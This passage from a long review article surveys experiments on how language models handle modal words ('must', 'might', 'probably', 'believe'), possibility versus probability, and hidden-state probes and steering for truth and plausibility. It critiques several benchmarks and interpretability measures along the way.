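| Qwen2-72B | 82.3 | 64.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1 | 82.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3 | 90.7 | 9.2 |

Almost no model ever swapped the two words. Llama3-8B got both versions right in 11.8 per cent of pairs and both wrong in under 2 per cent, whereas the two outcomes would have been equally common if the versions had made no difference to it. So even some small models respond to how many boxes are left, though a strong preference for one word mostly hides this. Their hidden states could hold more information about possibility than their answers suggest.

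All four model families did better when the right answer was "has to" than when it was "may", and in three of them the gap was wider in the larger model. They were therefore more prone to choosing "has to" when "may" was right, which is the worse error because it makes the sentence false. "The toy has to be in the blue box" is false if the toy could still be in the green box, whereas "The toy may be in the blue box" is true even when only the blue box is left, though weaker than it could be.

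A model might do well on the toy stories by counting exclusions, since two go with "has to" and one with "may". The stories about imagined alternatives pose the problem differently, yet the type of story had only small and inconsistent effects, which is some evidence against this shortcut. Li and colleagues tested no people, but they cite an earlier experiment with similar stories in which adults scored 97 to 100 per cent. The best model they tested came close to that. The toy stories can't show whether a model treats "must" as a sign of inference, because the speaker always reaches "has to" by elimination and never by looking in the box.

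### Inferences with "must", "might" and "probably"

In 2024 Holliday and colleagues asked 29 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether conclusions follow from given premises. On inferences where nobody disputes whether the conclusion follows, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5 per cent right when answering directly. Yet almost all the models accepted two simple fallacies. The first is to infer "The keys might be both upstairs and downstairs" from "The keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs." The second is to infer "They must be upstairs or they must be downstairs" from "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs."

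Some of the models' answers also contradicted each other. Suppose a toy is in box A or box B and nobody has looked yet. Here are three arguments of the kinds that Holliday and colleagues tested:

- **Plain:** If the toy isn't in A, it is in B. It isn't in B. So it is in A.
- **With "must":** If the toy isn't in A, it must be in B. It's not the case that it must be in B. So it is in A.
- **With "might":** If the toy isn't in A, it must be in B. It might not be in B. So it is in A.

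The plain argument is valid. In the other two, the premises are true before anyone looks, but they don't show that the toy is in A. Many models rejected the argument with "might" and accepted the one with "must". The same models agreed that "might not" implies "not must", so they had in effect accepted the conclusion they rejected. In symbols, with □ for "must", ◇ for "might", ¬ for "not" and ⊢ for "therefore":

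$$\Diamond\neg q \vdash \neg\Box q \quad\text{(accepted)}$$

$$p \to \Box q,\ \neg\Box q \vdash \neg p \quad\text{(accepted)}$$

$$p \to \Box q,\ \Diamond\neg q \vdash \neg p \quad\text{(rejected)}$$

The first line turns the premises of the third into those of the second, so it is inconsistent to accept the first two and reject the third. A classical logician could defend accepting all three, and most English speakers would reject the last two.

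Holliday and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralised from the plain argument (if p then q, not q, so not p), because the version with "must" looks the same and the version with "might" doesn't. That is roughly what the wording account predicts. With a similar pair built on "either ... or", the GPT-4 models contradicted themselves even when they reasoned step by step. The leading models still gave inconsistent answers when all the questions were in one conversation, and how often they did so depended heavily on the order of the questions. However, Wang and Shi found in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* that predicting models' answers to modal arguments requires the logical form as well as the probability of the text.

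In their July 2026 benchmark, Hasan and colleagues tested newer models on thirteen patterns, mostly about "probably", but not on this pair. For example, they told models that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. They put 14,320 such prompts to 29 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Their main score, the *competence floor*, is a model's accuracy on questions where the right answer is yes or its accuracy on questions where it is no, whichever is lower. A model that always answers yes scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

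I think these scores are too harsh on the stronger models, because the answer key is wrong for some of the benchmark's negated questions. Suppose Savir will probably come and Ashwin will probably come. It doesn't follow that both will probably come, but it may still be true. The benchmark asks whether it is *false* that both will probably come, and counts only "yes" as correct. If each has a 90 per cent chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is 81 per cent, so the correct answer in that case is "no".

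Another problem, which Hasan and colleagues themselves point out, is that people can hear a question with "not" as a request for agreement. "Does it not follow that...?" can mean "Surely it follows?" Gemma 4 31B scored 50 per cent on "does it follow" and "does it not follow" questions combined. Since it scored high on affirmative questions in general, it must have got nearly all the "does it follow" questions right and nearly all the "does it not follow" questions wrong. A model that was guessing would get about half of each wrong, so Gemma seems to have been answering the other reading of the question. Neither problem arises when the question is whether it is valid, or invalid, to draw the conclusion. On those questions Gemma 4 31B scored 100 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 88 and Opus 4.7 84.

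The affirmative questions give a fairer comparison:

| Model | Accepts valid inferences (%) | Rejects invalid ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 |

The weak models still score poorly on this measure. Only ten of the 29 exceed 50 per cent in both columns, and Qwen3 0.6B answers yes to nearly everything. But the best models mostly judge correctly what follows from "probably" and "must", even without reasoning first.

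Content still affects some models' answers. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference to "both" 96.5 per cent of the time when two people might come to one party, but only 56.5 per cent of the time when one person might attend an event and might give a presentation. Qwen3 14B's rejection rate fell from 100 per cent to 4 per cent. Someone who gives a presentation normally attends the event, so the second conclusion is a sensible guess, though it doesn't follow from the premises. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected both versions almost every time.

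### "Know", "believe" and "doubt"

"Ella believes" names the person whose information the claim depends on, which "might" doesn't do. In their second experiment, Li and colleagues used 30 stories from ToMi, a collection that tests whether models can follow what characters know. In one story, Ella leaves a patio where a pear is in a bottle, and Hunter then moves the pear to an envelope. The model has to complete sentences such as "I ___ Ella will look for the pear in the envelope" with "know", "believe" or "doubt". The best answer here is "doubt", because Ella didn't see Hunter move the pear.

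The same eight models scored between 36.4 and 72.8 per cent, where guessing would give about 33. Six of them never got all eight sentences about a story right, and the other two did so in at most 5.6 per cent of stories. All the model families did much better on facts about the pear than on predictions about the characters. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, in which the correct verb depends on the type of statement as well as the evidence. "I believe Ella will look in the bottle" is correct under this scoring, but a reader who has followed the story could reasonably say "I know". The low scores are hard to interpret without human answers for comparison.

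Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) put 13,000 questions to 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. Some had the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes whether or not p is true. GPT-4o got 98.2 per cent of these right when p was true and 64.4 per cent when p was false, while DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Their 2024 preprint, *Belief in the Machine*, also found that models did not firmly grasp that one can only know what is true.

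The paper's title overstates its results. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that p", their accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent if it was false. If the models couldn't tell belief from fact, they should also fail when the false belief is someone else's.

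Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer an explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They tested ten open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that the models often answered whether p is true instead of the question they were asked. Models got 25.1 per cent of the false-belief questions right when their written reasoning checked the facts, compared with 75.8 per cent when it didn't. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim varied the instructions. Accuracy on false claims with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent when the models were told not to check the facts, and fell to 37.2 per cent when they were told to check them.

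They also intervened inside the models to reduce how much the answer drew on the tokens of p. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while accuracy at judging whether p was false fell only slightly, from 83 to 80 per cent. The other nine models showed little or no clear benefit. So the models can mostly separate what a user believes from what is true, but a tendency to correct people interferes when they are instructed to do so.

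The verb matters as well. Among 18 expressions, the gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 28 points for "believe", 50 for "vaguely remember" and −14 for "seriously doubt". I wouldn't count the whole gap for "remember" as error. Like "know", "remember that" normally implies that the claim is true, so a person could deny remembering something that never happened. That doesn't explain the 49-point gap for "am certain", because a person can be certain of something false. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims held up when the user claimed up to 80 per cent confidence, then dropped by 18 to 48 points at 100 per cent.

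Recent frontier models follow other people's beliefs better than earlier models did. A 2026 LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on a strict measure that requires consistent answers to several versions of a question. People scored 87.5, and the best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3. In an easier test, from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the place where a character would wrongly look, while knowing the true location swayed human adults by 11 points.

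### Measuring how far a hedge shifts hidden states

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, looked for modality in hidden states directly. They made 3,114 pairs of prompts, one "certain" and one "uncertain", and ran them through three small models, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the two hidden states in a pair:

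$$\mathrm{MSU}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell,\text{certain})} - \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell,\text{uncertain})}\right\rVert_2$$

Here ℓ is the layer, N is the number of pairs, and the double bars denote vector length. Both hidden states come from the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, MSU rose from 2.67 at layer 0 to 31.96 at layer 15. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that models encode epistemic uncertainty progressively, and most strongly in their later layers.

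The prompts don't support that conclusion. Each contains a sentence with a gap and two options for filling it. In one about individuals taking responsibility for online privacy, option A is "must" and option B is "might". The certain and uncertain versions of a prompt both contain both modals and differ only in their last letter, which is A in the certain version and B in the uncertain one. MSU therefore compares the hidden states of two different letters. Some of the difference may come from what the letters stand for, but in the examples Sridhar and colleagues print, A is always the stronger word. The separate clusters of certain and uncertain prompts in their plots could equally reflect the difference between A and B.

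The sentences come from a collection of claims about public policy, so they aren't very clinical or epistemic either. In them, "must" states what people ought to do, so replacing it with "might" changes the kind of modality as well as its strength.

The growth with depth may also have a simpler explanation. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the vectors usually get longer. Suppose a pair has the states (3, 4) and (4, 3) at an early layer and (30, 40) and (40, 30) at a late one. The distance rises from 1.4 to 14.1 only because both vectors are ten times longer, and the angle between them stays the same. MSU does not correct for length, so the twelvefold rise in Llama could reflect longer vectors, a better-encoded distinction or both. Dividing each distance by the average length of the two vectors would help to separate these explanations.

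MSU also doesn't measure direction. If "might" shifts one hidden state by (3, 0) and another by (−3, 0), MSU is 3, though the average shift is zero and no common direction for uncertainty exists. The reported flips in the clusters' positions at late layers don't supply the missing information. Sridhar and colleagues found the axes of their plots separately for each layer, and their method leaves it arbitrary which end of an axis is positive, so two clusters can swap sides without any change in what the model represents.

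### Keeping the words the same

The answer letters A and B in MSU are an extreme case of a *lexical confound*, a difference in wording that accompanies the difference in meaning the experimenter wants to measure. Swapping the letters in half the prompts would control for them. Comparing "The water might be off" with "The water must be off" avoids the letters but still leaves a lexical confound, because a probe could be detecting the words "might" and "must" rather than their meanings, so the modals need other controls.

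Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, kept the modal and its sentence the same and changed what came before. "Alex must be at school" can state a rule or, after a parent finds an empty bedroom, draw a conclusion. Linguists call uses for obligation, permission and ability *root* uses, in contrast to epistemic ones. Başar and colleagues averaged the hidden states of "must" in each use to get two prototypes, then checked which prototype each new "must" was closer to. They did the same for "may". They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between vectors,

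$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which doesn't change if the vectors get longer.

On 160 matched items, Pythia 6.9B, the largest of the seven models tested, correctly classified 93 per cent of uses of "must" and 95 per cent of uses of "may". The much smaller GPT-2 did slightly better, with 97 and 96 per cent. Four tiny models trained on Wikipedia or on speech to children scored between 38 and 74 per cent.

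On isolated sentences from films and the European Parliament, the two larger forward-reading models defaulted to the more common use. Pythia got 98 per cent of root uses of "must" right but only 19 per cent of epistemic ones. In written American English, about 84 per cent of uses of "must" are root. When Pythia processes "must", it hasn't yet read the rest of the sentence, which often shows which use is meant. RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, got 87 per cent of the epistemic uses right.

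This is better evidence than MSU that models distinguish meanings of a modal, but it doesn't fully remove the confound. Stories about rules tend to use different words from stories about clues, and the hidden state of "must" may reflect that difference in topic. Repeating the procedure on "Alex", the word before "must", would help test this. If its hidden states separated the two uses equally well, the result would be evidence mostly about the context, not the modal. Even a clean separation would be compatible with Kratzer's theory, on which "must" has one meaning that applies to different sets of worlds.

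For possibility and necessity, an experimenter can leave the modals out altogether. In each of these stories, the hidden state to read is the one at the end, before the model chooses a word for the blue box:

| Boxes | Boxes ruled out | The toy ... be in the blue box |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue | red | must |
| red, green, blue | red | might |
| red, green, blue | red, green | must |
| red, green, yellow, blue | red, green | might |

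The first two stories can both end with "The toy isn't in the red box," so the number of excluded boxes doesn't distinguish them. A probe that learned from these two stories to associate three boxes with "might" would get the third story wrong. It could sort all four correctly by detecting whether another box is still open, but also by tracking probability. If the open boxes are equally likely, the chance that the toy is in the blue box is 100 per cent in the "must" stories and 50 per cent in the "might" stories.

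## Whether possibility is represented apart from probability

In the stories about toys and boxes, every box that hasn't been ruled out has a fair chance of holding the toy, so a probe that detects possibility looks much like one that detects probability. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs events that are possible but rare, or events that are common in general but ruled out by the evidence. Researchers have mostly used the first kind, testing whether a model treats odd but possible events, such as chilling a drink with snow, differently from impossible ones.

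### Sentence probability

The simplest check needs no probe. Adding up the logarithms of a model's next-token probabilities gives a score for the whole sentence:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

If a model's predictions reflect what can happen, a sentence about a possible event should outscore a similar sentence about an impossible one.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tried this on five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used a variant of the score for the two models that read in both directions. The models scored sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" higher than "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs. When the reversed event was unlikely rather than impossible, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the expected sentence higher in only 74 to 84 per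 cent of pairs. People's ratings were higher for the expected sentence in 95 per cent of those pairs.

These scores depend heavily on which words a sentence contains. Both versions of a pair contain the same words, so if plausibility dominated the score, when one version scored high the other would tend to score low. People's ratings showed this pattern for the pairs with laptops and teachers, with a correlation of −0.29. But the models' scores for the two versions were positively correlated, with values from 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the model and the type of pair.

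In the teacher and laptop pairs, the possible event is also the ordinary one, so a model could pick it for being ordinary. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two by giving each sentence several endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." can end with "doctor", "patient" or "guest", which are all possible, though only "doctor" is typical. It can also end with "medication" or "stamp", which are impossible. "Patient" and "medication" fit the topic, but "guest" and "stamp" don't. The results below are for Pythia 12B, the largest of ten models in its family. They use these example words to stand for types of ending, and each row covers about 150 sentence pairs.

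| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible ending scores higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100 |
| doctor | medication | 92.3 |
| patient | stamp | 94.8 |
| patient | medication | 73.5 |
| guest | stamp | 73.5 |
| guest | medication | 29.0 |

A model with no preference would score 50 per cent in the last row, so Pythia's lower score means it tends to give a higher probability to the word that fits the topic. Greater size doesn't help, since the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters, scored 29.7 per cent on the same comparison. Michaelov and colleagues also tested 35 other models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and none did better than chance on it. All were base models, which are trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

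This result makes sentence probability a poor measure of possibility, but the models may still represent the distinction. Topic, word frequency and style all affect which word comes next, and their effects can hide a model's representation of what is possible. The result is also consistent with the one-scale account, on which a model computes plausibility separately from its next-token probabilities.

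### Impossible events and senseless ones

People may not judge possibility by likelihood either. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases, each with four endings that they considered probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer and a sigh. They defined an inconceivable event as one that nobody can imagine happening even in a world with different laws of nature. One group of 149 people sorted the phrases into the four categories, with the inconceivable category labelled "nonsense". Another group of 50 rated how likely each event was on a slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

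| Category | People who chose this category (%) | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96 | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55 | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63 | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83 | 4.2 |

People mostly separated the impossible from the inconceivable, although 24 per cent of their answers called an impossible event nonsense. Yet their likelihood ratings for the two categories were statistically indistinguishable. Hu and colleagues conclude that people don't sort these events simply by applying thresholds to how likely they seem. They suggest that the two categories may differ in kind, much as asking a computer for the square root of 45 differs from asking it for the square root of the word "dog", which is the wrong type of input.

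The 100-point slider is too coarse to show whether people represent possibility separately from probability. If someone thinks of an impossible event as having a one-in-a-million chance and an inconceivable one as having a one-in-a-trillion chance, both ratings belong within 0.0001 points of zero. The two marks would look the same even if the person placed the events far apart on a single mental scale of probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people might still agree on an order if they had to rank the events directly.

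Five language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, gave probable endings the highest average probability, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. Probabilities estimated by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the models must have learned more than which phrases occur. These results are compatible with the failures that Michaelov and colleagues found, because Hu's team did not compare impossible endings that fit the topic with possible ones that don't.

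### Directions for kinds of possibility

Lepori and colleagues looked for the same four categories in hidden states. Their *modal difference vectors* are difference-in-means directions, six per model, one for each pair of categories. They built these vectors from the phrases in *Shades of Zero*, turned into full sentences. To tell a new probable sentence from a new impossible one, for example, the experimenter projects both hidden states onto the vector for that pair and labels the sentence that projects further along it as probable. The two methods can be compared directly because picking the sentence with the higher probability is the same kind of choice.

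Lepori's team then tested the vectors on sentences from three other collections. One contains biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The other two describe objects doing what only people can do, such as laptops buying teachers. Kauf's team and Michaelov's team call those events impossible, while Lepori's team classes them as inconceivable. In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories in the new collections.

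Only the modal difference vectors handled both of two difficult tests. The first pairs "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" with the same sentence ending in "microscope". Sentence probability tends to favour the microscope, as in Michaelov's experiment, whereas the vectors reliably pick the traveller. The second test reverses the order of the same words, so a method that only registers which words are present must fail. Sentence probability handled only the second test, and the directions of greatest variation handled only the first.

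In models with fewer than two billion parameters, the results were mixed, and sentence probability distinguished probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. Size may not be the only reason, because four of the six smaller models belong to the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019 and was trained on far less text than the newer models.

Nobody has tested the vector between impossible and inconceivable sentences on new material, because none of the three collections in the transfer tests contains both categories. In the original phrases, the inconceivable ending is always something abstract, such as a sigh, applause or a number, so a direction that only detects abstract words where an object should be would also separate those phrases.

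### The order in which the distinctions emerge

The vectors become reliable in the same order as models grow, as training proceeds and as a sentence passes through the layers. Models first distinguish inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Children are also slow to separate the improbable from the impossible, and preschoolers often say that a strange but possible event could not happen.

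We can compare this order with the likelihood ratings from *Shades of Zero*, since both concern the same events:

| Distinction | Order of emergence | Difference in mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and inconceivable | among the first | 0.8 |
| Probable and impossible | second | 87.2 |
| Probable and improbable | third | 46.6 |
| Improbable and impossible | last | 40.6 |

The last three rows match what a single scale of likelihood predicts, with the widest gap first and the narrowest last. The first row doesn't fit, because a gap of 0.8 should have been the hardest to detect if the models sorted events by likelihood alone. So the models seem to use something besides likelihood to pick out senseless sentences, although that could be as simple as noticing that a verb has the wrong kind of noun after it.

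Lepori and colleagues found a similar split when they correlated the vectors with people's ratings of sentences. Projections along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was. Projections along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated instead with how easy a sentence was to picture and how much it brought physical objects and places to mind. The improbable–impossible vector showed no clear pattern, correlating with likelihood, ease of picturing, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense.

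That third vector matters most for possibility because it separates improbable events from impossible ones, but the evidence that it is a feature separate from probability is also the weakest. People placed the improbable events near the middle of the slider, well above the impossible ones, so a direction that tracked only likelihood would also separate the two groups. A stricter test would use possible events that people rate as low as impossible ones, such as one person winning a national lottery three weeks running. If the vector still separated the lottery wins from an impossible event such as chilling a drink with fire, likelihood could not explain the difference.

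### The fit with human judgments

People often disagree about what is possible, and a good measure should show where they disagree. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three of the vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable), which reduced it to three numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning such numbers into probabilities, to predict what share of people would give each answer. To predict the answers for one sentence, they fitted the formula on all the others. Here are some results from Gemma-2-9B for events that someone is about to bring about, with the corresponding predictions from sentence probability:

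| Someone is about to... | People who say it is possible (%) | Predicted from the vectors (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| clean a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

Cleaning a cloud and cleaning a road have nearly the same sentence probability, but the vectors place them at opposite ends of the scale. The vectors place the five-day vigil in between, and people are divided on it. Their largest error in this table is on the five-year vigil, which they score as more possible than people do.

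The vectors have an advantage in this comparison because they supply three numbers per sentence, while sentence probability supplies one. But random directions and directions of greatest variation also supplied three numbers, and they predicted people's answers less well than the vectors did. For the four-way judgments, leaving out any one of the three vectors made the predictions worse. This could mean that the judgments have three distinct ingredients, or that each vector is a noisy measure of the same quantity and combining three gives a more accurate estimate than combining two.

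### Steering with the vectors

To test whether the vectors can affect what a model writes, Lepori and colleagues gave 30 unfinished sentences to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. While the model wrote the endings, they added a vector, multiplied by five, to the hidden state at every position in one layer. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a..." with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steered towards the impossible, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake". Steered towards the inconceivable, it produced "smile" and "good thing". Other attempts failed. For example, when Llama was steered towards the inconceivable, its endings still described possible events, such as someone hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club.

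Across all the sentences, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to the steered endings as the target moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. That is the right order, but steering too strongly could also produce it by damaging the output, and some of the steered endings contained fragments of web-page code. The experiment compared steering only with no steering. Adding random vectors of the same length would have shown how much of the drop in probability came from adding any vector of that size. Asking a steered model whether an event could happen would also help, because writing about impossible events is different from taking them to be possible.

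### Possible events that the evidence rules out

Even if these vectors tracked possibility perfectly, it would be the wrong kind for explaining "might". They concern event plausibility, whereas "might" depends on what a particular body of information leaves open. Suppose Mina's drink is cold and a friend wonders how she chilled it:

| Method | Plausibility of the event | What the friend knows | "Mina might have used it" |
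|---|---|---|---|
| ice | probable | nothing about Mina's kitchen | true |
| ice | probable | Mina had no ice | false |
| snow | improbable | Mina had no ice, and it was snowing | true |
| snow | improbable | there was no snow within reach | false |

Chilling a drink with ice is equally plausible in the first two rows, but Mina might have done it only in the first. The event in the last two rows is equally improbable in both, but they also differ in whether "might" applies. The reverse mismatch also occurs. As far as the householder knows, the pump might reach the water, but it physically can't.

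Event plausibility resembles Pr(φ) judged on general knowledge, while epistemic possibility depends on Pr(φ | information), the quantity that a threshold semantics uses. Lepori's sentences appear without a story that would supply information about the case, so a model can judge them only on general knowledge, and the two kinds of possibility can't differ.

A variant of the experiment could separate them. The experimenter would put "Mina chilled the drink using ice" after three different stories: one that rules out ice, one that leaves the method open, and one in which Mina uses ice. A direction for event plausibility should give about the same score each time. A direction for epistemic possibility should give a low score only after the first story, because an event that is known to have happened is also compatible with what is known. A direction for probability given the story should rise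 from the first story to the second and again to the third. The experiment needs the open story because the other two alone can't distinguish possibility from truth.

### Reading what a text leaves open

An early study came close to this design. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried to read from hidden states what a text establishes, excludes and leaves undetermined. They took a text's information state to be the set of all situations that fit the text so far. A proposition gets the label T if it is true in all of those situations, F if it is false in all of them, and "?" if it is true in some and false in others. If we set aside assumptions about what is normal, these labels also fix the truth of modal sentences:

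| Label of φ | Must φ | Might φ | Might not φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | true | true | false |
| F | false | false | true |
| ? | false | true | true |

A probe that recovered the three labels for new texts would thus have recovered epistemic possibility, without any modal words in the text.

Li, Nye and Andreas further trained two models, BART and T5, on transcripts of simple games. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms and handles objects. If the player has found a key but hasn't tried it in the door, the proposition that the key fits the door is labeled "?" because the player doesn't know whether it is true. To test a proposition, the researchers ran a short sentence expressing it through the same model and averaged the hidden states. They also averaged the model's hidden states across every mention of the relevant objects in the transcript. A simple classifier then used the two averages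 to label the proposition T (true), F (false) or "?".

With T5, the classifier got every proposition right for 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects, and it got the complete state of the game right 53.8 per cent of the time. Much of the first figure can be reached without a language model, because always guessing the most common state of each object gives 81.8 per cent. But that guess gets the complete state right only 1.8 per cent of the time, so the hidden states carry a good deal of information about the particular game.

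It is less clear how much of this concerns undetermined facts, because the main results don't report accuracy separately for "?". Games of this kind may also repeatedly leave the same sorts of facts open, such as which key fits which door, and a classifier could learn which facts are usually open without tracking what the player has found out.

The study's causal evidence doesn't help with undetermined facts either. It comes from a different game, Alchemy, in which players pour and drain coloured liquids, and every Alchemy text begins by listing the contents of all the beakers, so nothing in it is ever undetermined. The researchers took one text in which the first beaker had been emptied and another in which the second had, then copied the hidden states for the second beaker from the second text into the first. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4 per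 cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts. So the model does use the information about the beakers in these hidden states.

Later work on how models track situations has largely dropped the third label. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews probes that read a game board from a model's hidden states, with each of the 64 squares labelled empty, black or white. A square labelled empty is known to be empty, so none of these labels means undetermined. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses probes for whether a given object is in a given box, with only true and false as labels. An object that the text hasn't yet placed anywhere is labelled false, although for epistemic possibility it should be labelled undetermined.

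An experimenter who wants to restore the third label should read the hidden states after the question has appeared in the text. In the second study, Llama 3.1 70B did not hold the contents of all the boxes in its final hidden state, and it gathered the facts about one box only after a question about that box had appeared. Unlike BART and T5, models that read forwards can't revise their hidden states for an early mention of an object using later text. A probe applied at the end of Mina's story might therefore find nothing, even in a model that would answer correctly when asked about the ice.

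Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no probe of epistemic possibility itself, although one may exist. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) comes closest. It tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements derived from 17 philosophical puzzles, which Lee labelled as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. A linear probe separated the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Chance is 0.5, and a probe given only the statements' length reached 0.54.

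The probe put underdetermined statements in the same class as contradictions, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes what is open from what is impossible. The model's answers suggest that it often doesn't, at least for puzzles like these, since it called seven of the twelve underdetermined statements paradoxes. "Underdetermined" here also doesn't mean that information is missing. One puzzle is whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. Someone who knew the full history of every plank could still be unsure, whereas looking in Mina's freezer might settle the question about the ice.

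## Whether models mark what they do not know apart from what is false

What a model learned in training, its *parametric knowledge*, can leave a question open, just as a text can. A model that knows Riga is in Latvia should answer no when asked whether Riga is in Estonia, but if asked about a town that appears nowhere in its training text, it should say it doesn't know. If its hidden states only reflect how well a claim fits what it has learned, the false claim and the unknown one could look much alike, since neither fits. Research on this question grew out of a simpler search for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

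### A direction for truth, and the trouble with "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded hidden states while Llama 2 models read simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a direction that separated true from false statements on one topic mostly did so on others. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy. They also added a direction computed from statements about cities to Llama 2 13B's hidden states while the model labelled translations as true or false. On false translations, this moved the model's answer 85 per cent of the way to the answer it gave on true ones.

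The direction did not simply track how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the sentence false. Among negated translations, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89, and probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such data. Yet steering along the direction for likely text moved the 13B model's answers on false translations 70 per cent of the way towards its answers on true ones, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain.

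Negation caused trouble for truth probes as well. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann reported that earlier probes could fail on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark saw a likely reason in Llama 2 13B: at one layer, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was at roughly a right angle to the direction for negated ones. They suggested that the model tracks both truth and close association, such as the link between Beijing and China. Write *T* for the change in hidden state that goes with truth and *A* for the change that goes with association. "Paris is in France" has both, while "Paris is not in Japan" is true without the association. The directions from false to true are therefore

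$$d_{\text{plain}} = T + A, \qquad d_{\text{negated}} = T - A.$$

If *T* and *A* are at right angles, multiplying the two directions together gives

$$d_{\text{plain}} \cdot d_{\text{negated}} = \lVert T\rVert^2 - \lVert A\rVert^2.$$

When association is the stronger signal, the result is negative and the two directions are roughly opposite. When the signals are equal, the directions are at right angles, and when truth is stronger, they begin to align. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence from the early to the late layers of the 13B model. Averaging the two directions cancels *A*, which explains why training a probe on statements together with their negations helped.

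In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described this structure more generally, as a plane with two directions. One direction separates all true statements from false ones, and the sign of the other flips with *polarity*, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. They found such a plane in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. According to a summary of the paper, a classifier built on this finding labelled simple statements true or false with 94 per cent accuracy. It had no third label for claims about which the model has learned nothing.

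### A third answer besides true and false

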